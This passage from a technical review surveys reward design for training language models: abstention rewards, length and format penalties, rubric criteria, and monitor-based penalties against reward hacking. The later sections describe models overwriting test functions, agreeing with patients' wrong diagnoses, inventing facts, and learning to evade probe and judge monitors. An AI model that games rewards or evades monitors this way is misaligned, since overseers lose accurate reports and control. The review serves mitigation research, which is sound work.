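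The extra errors follow from KARL's reward. If the model always attempts a question and has a 10% chance of being right each time, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one correct answer 57% of the time. KARL penalises abstaining in those groups, so it encourages the model to answer at much lower confidence than the ternary reward does. When the first stage used the right-or-wrong reward for every question, the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage could not bring abstentions back because there were none to reward.

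*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao et al., 2026) keeps the ternary reward and changes only the advantage of abstentions. After normalisation, it adds 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's advantage, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the rollouts that attempt one. In a group with one correct answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions, p̂ is 0.25. The abstentions' advantage rises from 0.38 to 0.88, while the correct answer's stays at 1.89. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 instead would reduce the correct answer's normalised advantage to 1.26, weakening a rare and valuable signal.

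The measured benefit is small. In one training run of 20 steps, TIAR was better than the ternary reward at abstaining on the right questions in 17 of 31 datasets, and average accuracy was almost the same. TIAR also seems poorly suited to preventing collapse. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, p̂ is 0, so TIAR adds a full point to an advantage that already favours abstaining.

AWA-RL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, addresses collapse more directly. Before training with abstentions, it measures the model's success rate p on each question. The base reward for abstaining is then

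1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. For a question with a 25% success rate, the reward is 0.75 at γ = 1 but only about 0.24 at γ = 0.2, so at the lower setting it is just worth attempting an answer. AWA-RL also compares how often the model abstains in each batch with the rate these success rates imply. If the model abstains too often, the reward for abstaining falls, and it can become negative.

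The table shows averages over three benchmarks. Precision is accuracy on the questions that the model answered.

| Starting model | Reward for abstaining | Accuracy | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example searches | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| | 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| 5,000 example searches | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| | 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
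| | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

AWA-RL avoided the collapse, and with the better-prepared model it achieved higher accuracy and precision than the fixed reward of 0.2. But the correction has to act early, because it has no effect on groups where every rollout abstains. Developers also need an extra pass through the training questions to measure p, and they still have to choose γ. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may make models abstain more often on topics they know less well, such as minority cultures.

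### Scoring confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below the chosen threshold. The training reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. For an answer with probability q of being correct, the expected reward is highest when c = q, so honest confidence pays.

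The weight α on correctness has to be greater than 1. With the confidence terms alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while a model that deliberately gives wrong answers and reports 0 earns 1. With α = 2, the first model earns 1.39 and the second still earns 1.

This method avoids the collapse because every rollout contains an answer, so the probability of answering cannot fall to zero. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(q − c), which is zero only when the confidence is correct. During training on the same mix of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions with confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, these figures reached 94% and 98%.

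Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small trained component, so their results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words. Damani and colleagues' earlier method, RLCR, trains models to write a confidence alongside the answer, using correctness and the Brier score. In a later comparison, He and colleagues tested RLCR against RLEC at confidence targets from 0 to 0.9. At each target p, a correct answer scored 1 − p, a wrong one −p and an abstention 0, and the scores were averaged over the targets. RLCR scored higher on the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 to 0.214), while RLEC scored higher on a 30-billion-parameter one (0.261 to 0.236).

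With RLCR, developers can change the threshold after training, but they need separate software to withhold answers. RLEC abstains without such software when the prompt includes a target. RLCR stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so moving the threshold from 0.72 to 0.78 would change nothing. RLEC's abstention rate rose fairly smoothly as the researchers increased the target in steps of 0.01.

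## Penalties for known exploits of format, length and style

Before training begins, developers can name faults other than wrong answers, such as skipping the reasoning that the instructions require, padding answers, or opening every reply with the same word. Programs and judge models can detect many of these faults with little compute, so developers often subtract a penalty for each one from the task reward.

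### A reward for medical exam questions

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions from medical board exams. The models had to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. Earlier work had found that models trained this way sometimes stated the answer at once in the space for reasoning, or wrote their reasoning outside it. The reward penalises both:

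R = 1.0 · C − 0.5 · A − 0.3 · S

C is 1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. A is the penalty for skipping the reasoning. A small model measures how closely the reasoning section resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", and A equals the highest similarity if it passes a threshold and zero otherwise. S is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

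Training used 1,000 questions. The table shows results on 200 other questions from the same exams and 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader benchmark. Violations are responses that either detector flagged.

| Model | Training | Exam: accuracy | Violations | Health: accuracy | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| | Without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
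| | With penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| | Without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| | With penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

The penalties clearly reduced violations for Qwen. For Llama, violations dropped by about ten responses on the exam questions, and both measures got slightly worse on the health questions. Bin Tarek and Beheshti attribute this to the wider knowledge that MMLU-Pro requires. That could explain the lower accuracy but doesn't obviously explain the increase in violations. With 200 questions, the differences may also be due to chance.

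The same detectors set the penalties and counted the violations, so a model that only learned to avoid the listed phrases would appear to have improved. In a survey, 15 people mostly preferred the penalised Llama model's responses to those of the untrained model, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

The weights may also have been too small. The formula doesn't specify the reward for a correct answer in the wrong format. If such an answer still earns the full point, a correct response that skips the reasoning gets at least 0.5 after penalties, while a carefully reasoned wrong answer gets 0. The learning algorithm compares each reward with an estimate of the average reward, which is at most 0.4 when the model is right 40% of the time. Training would then make correct responses without reasoning more likely, though not as strongly as correct responses with reasoning.

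### Charging for length

Reinforcement learning tends to make responses longer. Reward models often favour long answers, and with an answer key, extra reasoning can slightly raise the chance of being right. The simplest remedy charges for every token:

R − λℓ

where R is the task reward and ℓ is the length. *DAPO* charges only for responses that approach a maximum length L. The penalty is zero up to L − B, where B is the width of a buffer zone, and rises in a straight line to 1 at L.

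Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply instead of subtracting. Their method, GR³, uses the reward

R / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄)

where ℓ̄ is the average length in the group and α is typically 0.33. The table applies the three rules to an invented group of four responses, with a charge of 0.1 per thousand tokens for the first rule, and L = 12,000 and B = 4,000 for the second.

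| Response | Charge per token | Charge near the limit | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Correct, 11,000 tokens | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

With the per-token penalty, a long correct response scores no higher than a short wrong guess. With GR³, every correct response scores higher than every wrong one, and a wrong response gains nothing by being short. In the brevity experiments described earlier, multiplying failed because a long correct answer scored zero. The GR³ factor shrinks as a response gets longer but never reaches zero.

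A multiplicative penalty can also close a loophole in a scoring rule. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions that people show in videos. The scoring rule ignored synonyms, so extra words cost nothing, and each one was another chance to match the reference answer. The model learned to produce long lists. Lian and colleagues tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the score when the model gives more words (n) than the reference answer contains (m):

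| Factor | Value for m = 4, n = 8 | Benchmark score | Stopped overlong lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 68.39 | No |
| log m / log n | 0.67 | 68.05 | Yes |
| m / n | 0.50 | 67.79 | Yes |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.20 | 67.60 | Yes |

The strictest penalty also made the reward deteriorate during training. The other two performed about equally well when averaged over three runs. All three penalties seem to have reduced performance by less than a point, and perhaps not at all, because the benchmark uses the same scoring rule and so also credits padding. The logarithmic factor is usually the mildest, but if the reference has only one word, log m is zero and a second word in the response reduces the reward to zero.

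### When shorter answers get worse

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested the per-token penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, with λ set to 0.005. After 50 training steps, the average response on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

On these problems, the average reward rose from 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4, or about 0.147, before training to 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4, or about 0.209, after 50 steps. The policy gained more reward from shorter responses than it lost from fewer correct answers. The original behaviour would have earned more only if λ had been below about 0.0037.

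Li and colleagues found the same problem with every value of λ they tried in a subtractive penalty. The next table compares GR³ with ordinary GRPO and four published models that other teams trained to reason briefly. All started from the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. AIME is the harder of the two maths tests.

| Model | AIME 2024: accuracy | Tokens | MATH: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
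| Starting model | 52.4% | 13,213 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
| LC-R1 | 47.9% | 7,548 | 89.1% | 1,546 |
| Laser | 51.7% | 4,931 | 92.4% | 1,580 |
| AdaptThink | 51.5% | 11,070 | 90.6% | 2,011 |
| DLER | 49.5% | 3,272 | 93.2% | 1,650 |
| GRPO | 57.1% | 11,079 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
| GR³ | 60.1% | 7,923 | 94.0% | 1,764 |

The four brief models all lost accuracy on AIME, though two gained slightly on MATH. Their training differed in other ways, so the comparison between GR³ and GRPO is the most informative. In that comparison, the penalty reduced token use and improved accuracy. In code generation, GR³ used about a third fewer tokens on one benchmark but scored slightly lower (41.6 versus 42.4).

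GR³ also kept responses short in chat, where the reward model favoured long answers. Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and raised the model's score from 77.2 to 90.6. GR³ reached 92.8 with 1,178 tokens, so the extra length contributed little or nothing to quality.

Too much reasoning can make a response less accurate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several length controls on three models and found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. Beyond the peak, a model's most common answer to a question kept improving, but its individual answers varied more. A length penalty therefore helps a model whose responses are longer than the peak length but harms one whose responses haven't reached it. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a collapse in accuracy once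 responses become shorter than the model needs.

Penalising only correct answers for length removes the incentive to guess, but it can still reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues tested one such rule, which penalises correct responses that are long relative to their group. Accuracy on MATH was 87.2% with plain GRPO, 76.0% with a penalty weight of 0.01 and 60.5% with a weight of 0.2, while accuracy on AIME barely changed. A plausible reason is that on easy problems every rollout is often correct, so rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies even a tiny length penalty. GR³ discards groups in which every rollout earns the maximum reward.

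Difficult problems need more reasoning, so a uniform length penalty affects them most. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct responses by s^γ, where s is the share of rollouts that solve the problem and γ is a constant. With γ = 1, a correct response to a problem that the policy solves a quarter of the time receives a quarter of the usual penalty. Responses that reach the maximum length without finishing still receive the full penalty, which discourages rambling even on difficult problems.

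A penalty on total length also penalizes useful steps as much as repetition. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for every step severely reduced accuracy on AIME. A selective penalty shortened the average response from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens with no loss of average accuracy. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) is even more selective. It adds penalties only to tokens where the model was unsure what to write next, and only in the part of a correct response that exceeds the length of an efficient response from the same group.

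*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that suggests search queries, warns that a policy can meet a target length by repeating itself. Under a steady length penalty with no quality check, the model eventually stopped reasoning before it could learn to keep its suggestions relevant.

### Rubrics with negative items

For open-ended questions, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. A judge model checks each criterion separately. Criteria with positive weights describe what a good response contains, and those with negative weights describe faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

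R = [Σ₊ w · g + Σ₋ |w| · (1 − g)] / Σ |w|

where w is a criterion's weight, g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ are sums over the positive and negative criteria. Suppose a medical rubric gives weights of 5 and 3 to two useful facts and −2 to recommending a dangerous dose. A response with only the first fact scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, or 0.5 if it also recommends the dangerous dose. The formula pays for avoiding a fault instead of charging for committing it, but the two differ only by a constant, so GRPO treats them alike.

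*V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, is stricter. A confirmed fault cancels the credit for the final answer and all the positive criteria.

Direct tests of whether negative criteria help have given mixed results. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical conversations with and without "pitfall" criteria written by a language model, and found a minimal difference. The paper suggests that good negative criteria are hard to generate because the writer has to anticipate how the model being trained will fail.

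*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared scoring a response as a whole with crediting or penalising individual reasoning steps, and found that a penalty's effect depends on where it is applied. Accuracy without any rubric was 67.3%.

| Criteria | Whole response | Individual steps |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 68.5% | 71.4% |
| Pitfalls only | 67.7% | 72.0% |
| Bonuses only | 68.0% | 70.9% |
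| All three | 69.0% | 72.5% |

The pitfalls were the least useful criteria when applied to whole responses and the most useful when applied to steps. The differences within each column are small, but the pattern makes sense because a penalty on a whole response also discourages its good steps.

Negative criteria can also protect the judge from manipulation. *AdvancedIF* (2025) added criteria for this purpose. Without them, the model tended to write overlong responses and insert irrelevant artifacts that misled the judge into giving high scores. This evidence is only qualitative.

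Mahmoud and colleagues studied the effects of training with rubrics that include few checks for faults. In their medical and science rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something was absent, and no criterion had a negative weight. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the medical prompts with a fairly reliable judge, then had three leading models compare the trained model's responses with the untrained model's.

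The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The model had learned to cover more of the listed points in longer answers that also contained more false claims.

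Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that missing penalties are a likely cause, but they did not train a model with additional negative criteria to test this. Writing such criteria for every prompt also takes a lot of work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) needs no new criteria, because it leaves the rubric as it is and randomly chooses which criteria count each time.

### Writing penalties during training

Developers can only list the faults they anticipate. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, developed Dynalize, which finds faults as they emerge and adds penalties for them during training. The reward is

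r = r_RM − λ · (number of listed faults in the response)

where r_RM is the reward model's score and λ is 0.5. Every five training steps, the method updates its list:

1. It samples 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 groups, and marks whether the reward model scored each one above or below its group's average.
2. A large language model, GLM 5.2, looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour but that make responses worse. It describes each habit as a fault that a judge could recognise in a single response, and it must find the habit in at least two groups.
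3. A second check discards proposals that existing penalties already cover. At most one new penalty joins the list.

A smaller model judges every rollout against the whole list. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled rollout triggers it. The updates run in the background, so they don't delay training.

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks. In counselling, the model wrote the next reply in a conversation, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, it wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on readers' preferences. They measured quality separately with MindEval, which rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100. In the table, "late" is the average over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

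| Task | Training | Best checkpoint | Late | Step 200 | Late reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. Dynalize ended with lower reward model scores but better benchmark results. In counselling, its lead late in training was 0.45. Of that, 0.30 came from the decline of the reward-model-only run, which developers could have avoided by stopping at that run's best checkpoint. The remaining 0.15 is an improvement that early stopping would not have provided.

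GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, so it might have favoured responses that avoided the faults it had listed. Two other models also judged the counselling conversations, and Dynalize still had a late advantage of 0.46 with one and 0.64 with the other. No other model judged the creative writing responses.

About half of the counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid stock phrases. The score on that criterion was 2.52 with the reward model alone and 3.66 with Dynalize. The other four scores rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points, so style improved more than clinical quality.

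### The habits that Dynalize found

The clearest example in counselling was the habit of opening replies with "Okay". With the reward model alone, the share of replies that did so grew from almost none to about 60%. Under Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered the habit. An occasional "Okay" is harmless, but the model sounds mechanical when most replies open with it. Other penalties covered asking several questions at once, offering the patient a menu of options, and explaining, unasked, why a technique works.

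By the end of training on creative writing with the reward model alone, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Similar repetition appeared in the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the online forum where the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

Dynalize added 20 penalties in counselling and 15 in creative writing. Over 90% of replies from the model trained without penalties showed at least one fault from the final counselling list. They averaged more than four faults each, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at a low rate.

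The method also worked in conversations of up to four turns between the policy and a simulated patient. Baldo and colleagues had thought that the reward model might detect repetition once its input included the policy's earlier replies, but training with the reward model alone led to the same decline.

Five of the 20 counselling penalties describe nearly the same habit, explaining the reasons behind a technique at too much length, even though the second check was supposed to remove duplicates. A reply that triggers all five loses 2.5 points, so the total penalty for this habit can be five times the penalty that λ sets for one item. Baldo and colleagues report no runs with other values of λ or with a fixed list of penalties, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on updating the list during training.

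### Retraining the reward model

If a reward model rewards bad habits, the more obvious remedy is to correct it. Baldo and colleagues tried this with the counselling faults Dynalize had found. They built about 15,000 pairs of replies, with both replies in each pair answering the same prompt. The preferred reply had no listed faults and a high score from the original reward model, and the other had at least one listed fault. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 training examples and trained a new reward model.

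The new reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences was almost unchanged, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%. The MindEval score of a policy trained on this reward model alone again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Adding Dynalize again improved the results.

During that run, Dynalize listed 15 faults, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first set. One new fault was closing a conversation with a fragment as short as "Night." Many of the original faults involved excessive length, so the retraining may have overcorrected. However, at least five of the 15 closely match earlier faults, such as asking several questions at once and restating the patient's words before asking a question, so the retraining seems not to have fully removed the old weaknesses.

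### Can the policy exploit the added terms?

These results bear on Yang and colleagues' objection that each component added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit. *LongTraceRL* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence for this objection. It trains models to answer questions about long texts, with one reward for the answer and another based on a rubric. When wrong answers could also earn the rubric reward, the combined reward ended higher, but the average benchmark score fell from 59.0 to 57.1. The policy had shifted towards listing plausible names from the text. Giving the rubric reward only for correct answers prevented this.

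*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* reports a more severe failure. When the step scores were not normalised across rollouts, the model began putting all its reasoning into a single step, and accuracy fell to 56.8%, far below the result without a rubric. In *AffectGPT-RL*, using all five rewards worked less well than using two. Lian and colleagues attribute this to interference between the rewards, so it is weaker evidence of exploitation.

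The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues, by contrast, that reward hacking often arises because the reward is "too compressed", and that more detailed signals leave fewer loopholes. Dynalize supports this view, since its policy exploited the reward model when that was the only signal, and adding up to 20 penalties improved the results. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics contained many criteria and still failed, but nearly all of those criteria rewarded adding content.

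The number of reward terms seems to matter less than how much a policy can gain from one of them without doing the task. A policy can gain a lot under a per-token penalty by giving up on reasoning, and an ungated rubric reward gives credit for wrong answers. Each Dynalize penalty subtracts half a point for a narrow habit, so a policy gains little by avoiding the penalty, and the reward model still scores everything else.

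Narrow penalties are easier to get around, however. In one of Baldo and colleagues' sample conversations, the model trained without penalties opens with "Okay" and the Dynalize model opens with "Got it." A fixed penalty on particular words would allow a policy to swap one filler for another, though one example doesn't show that this happened here. Habits can also return after their penalties lapse. In the creative writing run, Dynalize added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and had to add it again at step 45.

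## Penalising cheating that an imperfect monitor detects

A judge model that misses an occasional "Okay" does little harm, but missing a cheat matters more because a successful cheat earns the full task reward, often on problems that the policy can't yet solve honestly. Developers usually look for cheating with a monitor, a classifier that flags unwanted behaviour in rollouts. Some monitors are language models that read the response, while others are probes, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations. Both kinds make mistakes, and training against them can make the mistakes more common.

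### Three environments with a loophole

The most detailed study of this problem is *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, with its reasoning switched off, in three environments:

- **Coding.** The policy solves medium and hard LeetCode problems. It earns 3.0 for passing all the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, but it can overwrite the function that runs the tests.
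- **Medical chat.** The policy answers patients' questions, each of which ends by suggesting a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. It earns 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer, and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient.
- **Biographies.** The policy writes a paragraph about a famous person. The reward adds up scores for accuracy, quality and detail, and detail counts double, so the policy can gain by inventing facts.

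The model began cheating during ordinary training, whereas earlier experiments often used prompts or fine-tuning to induce cheating. In the biography environment, unmonitored training raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96 and cut the accuracy score from 0.23 to 0.11. When detail had the same weight as the other scores, accuracy rose to 0.49.

Each setup ran ten times with different random seeds. In the coding environment, a run counts as hacking if cheats come to outnumber correct responses, or if the policy largely stops producing correct responses. Without a monitor, all ten coding runs counted as hacking.

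The team had released an early version of the coding environment in December 2025, with a preliminary benchmark of interventions. A workshop paper followed, and then the full study in November 2026. The full study is more cautious than the workshop paper's abstract. It concludes that no intervention fully stopped reward hacking without some loss of performance.

### When cheating pays

The default penalty in the coding environment is 3.0, equal to the reward for passing. A detected cheat therefore gets a total reward of 0.5, the same as an honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests.

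Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time, on cheats and honest attempts alike. A cheat then earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

By the time cheating took off, the policy could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. An honest attempt earns on average

0.35 × 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honest work earns more reward than cheating if the monitor is accurate enough. When the monitor is right only 70% of the time, cheating earns more than twice as much as honest work (1.4 versus 0.65).

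In general, let C be the reward for passing, P the penalty, q the chance of solving the problem honestly, r the share of cheats that the monitor catches and f its false positive rate. Honest work pays better when

(r − f) · P > (1 − q) · C

The reward for compiling cancels out. With P equal to C and q at 0.35, r has to exceed f by more than 0.65.

Wong and colleagues measured r and f for several real monitors before training. Putting their figures into the formulas above gives the following average rewards.

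| Monitor | Cheats caught | False positives | Cheating earns | Honest work earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 67.0% | 4.2% | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 87.1% | 4.7% | 0.89 | 1.41 |

With the probe, cheating has a higher expected reward than not cheating, even before the policy has learned anything about the monitor. With the Qwen judge, the two are about equal despite its overall accuracy of 86%, because most of its errors are missed cheats, which raise the expected reward for cheating.

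In the experiments, most runs still hacked, whether the penalty came from the probe or the Qwen judge. The policy solved slightly more problems after training against the judge than before training, and slightly fewer after training against the probe.

The calculation also uses a fixed catch rate for the monitor, but a policy can learn to satisfy a monitor while still misbehaving. In three runs trained against the Qwen judge, the judge's accuracy on the policy's responses fell by 43%. Accuracy also fell by 30% to 34% for three other judges not used in training, so a second judge is a weaker check on the first than it seems.

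Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes leave no pattern for the model to learn. This was true even of the 70% monitor, although we can calculate that cheating should increase expected reward under it. The result is largely consistent with that calculation because the real monitors performed poorly.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies the same kind of calculation to agents in general. If breaking a safety rule earns more on average than following it, even after penalties, training favours treating the rule as an obstacle and not as evidence of what the developers want. More training can then make the agent less safe by making it better at avoiding the monitor. Baum argues that improving the monitor helps but doesn't resolve the underlying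 problem. The inequality above gives a little more reason for hope, since a good enough monitor does make honest work earn more than cheating, but the reward doesn't guarantee that the monitor will stay good enough as the policy changes.

Very hard tasks are the worst case, because as q approaches zero, a penalty equal to the reward deters cheating only if the monitor is perfect. Hochberg's *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which a system can also conceal its cheating, at some loss to itself. A penalty can restore honest effort on tasks the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks it produces concealed cheating, provided that the system loses less by concealing than it would from the penalty, and that concealed cheating brings a higher return than honest work.

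As an alternative, Hochberg suggests rewarding an honest report that a task can't be solved. Under the Qwen judge, however, cheating earns 1.48, so a report would have to earn about 1.5 to compete. At that level, reporting failure would also beat honest effort on every problem that the policy solves less than about 37% of the time. The policy could then collapse into abstention, as seen in factual question answering.

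### Penalising or screening

Wong and colleagues compared three ways of using a monitor's score. A proportional penalty grows with the score, so almost every response receives some penalty. A threshold penalty is a fixed amount, applied only when the score passes a cutoff. Screening drops flagged responses from the training update.

The table covers a group with one caught cheat, one missed cheat and two honest failures. It gives each rollout's advantage before any division by the standard deviation.

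| Rollout | No monitor | Penalty of 3.0 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught cheat | +1.50 | −0.75 | Dropped |
| Missed cheat | +1.50 | +2.25 | +2.00 |
| Each honest failure | −1.50 | −0.75 | −1.00 |

Penalising a caught cheat lowers the group's average reward, so training reinforces a missed cheat more strongly than it would with no monitor. The penalty also trains the policy on a direct comparison between caught and missed cheats. Screening removes that comparison but still rewards the missed cheat.

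The researchers also varied the size of the penalty and the monitor's cutoff. They measured the monitor's influence as the size of its penalties relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps. Models hacked less often in runs where the monitor had more influence (a correlation of −0.65). With probes, these runs also showed somewhat more learned evasion, but the correlation was weaker (0.24 in magnitude).

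When penalties were light or infrequent, the policy kept cheating and did not need to evade the monitor, as the inequality predicts. With the penalty at half the reward for passing and a 35% solve rate, r would have to exceed f by 1.3 for the penalty to deter cheating, which is impossible.

Heavy penalties also caused the policy to stop solving problems. With a proportional penalty at twice the usual weight, the policy in 40% of runs returned useless responses that the monitor did not flag. At this weight, the average penalty was about as large as the reward for passing, so the policy was mainly optimising to avoid the penalty.

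False positives make this worse. Suppose a group contains three honest failures that the monitor wrongly flags and one useless program that it doesn't flag. With a penalty of 3.0, each honest failure gets a reward of −2.5 and the useless program gets 0.5, which gives the useless program an advantage of +2.25. Degeneration was rare, occurring in 12 of the study's 670 runs, and two of those 12 cases came from a different reward scheme rather than a monitor.

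Screening with probes prevented the policy from learning to shift its activations away from what the probe detects, but some runs still hacked in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

Screening failed in four of ten runs even when it used the true labels. The label covered only rollouts that replaced the tests and had no correct solution. Rollouts that replaced the tests and also solved the problem stayed in the update and earned full reward, so replacing the tests kept spreading. Failed attempts to cheat also stayed in. Screening seems to need a broad definition of cheating, even if that throws away some good rollouts.

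Large penalties can reduce cheating when the detector stays accurate during training. *hacktrace* (2026) trained coding models with a penalty based on a new cheating detector. Under plain GRPO, 82% to 91% of the responses that passed the visible tests were cheats, and 5% to 8% of all attempts passed honestly. With the new detector and a penalty weight of 10, cheats fell to 1.5% of passes and honest passes rose to 30.8% of attempts. In a longer experiment with a weight of 1, the cheating rate was 0.0% with the new detector and 50.9% with a rival detector, but the rival did better at a weight of 0.5. The policy learned to evade a simpler detector based on word frequencies.

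As with the Qwen Team's coding model, the rise in honest passes is more convincing than the drop in cheating. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports three runs with a probe penalty in which 95% to 97% of the final responses still passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, compared with 98% without any monitor. A developer who watched only the monitor's score could miss this.

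### Easier problems and better judges

The inequality suggests that raising q would also reduce cheating. Wong and colleagues raised it by mixing easier problems into the coding environment. The model cheated in every unmonitored run on the standard problems, where its starting score was 20%, but in only 60% of runs on the easiest set, where its starting score was 49%. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and the trained policy scored about 4 percentage points higher on the same test problems. Doubling the length of training on that set made little difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the cheating.

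In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) offer more direct evidence that a scarcity of rewards for honest solutions causes the problem. They gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, write access to the tests on LeetCode problems. At first the models tried to cheat and mostly failed. After about ten steps they turned to honest solutions, but these gave them few successes to learn from, and around step 25 they went back to cheating and succeeded.

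The researchers then limited how many correct rollouts could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. On easier problems with no limit, Phi-4-mini never returned to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did.

Better judges helped too, but tests before training did not identify them. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost the same catch rate and false positive rate on a fixed set of responses. Yet the policy trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of the test problems, while the policy trained with Qwen solved 12.7%. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy as the policy changed, but with only four judges, this is suggestive at best. Letting the judge reason before giving its score helped Qwen but made GLM worse.

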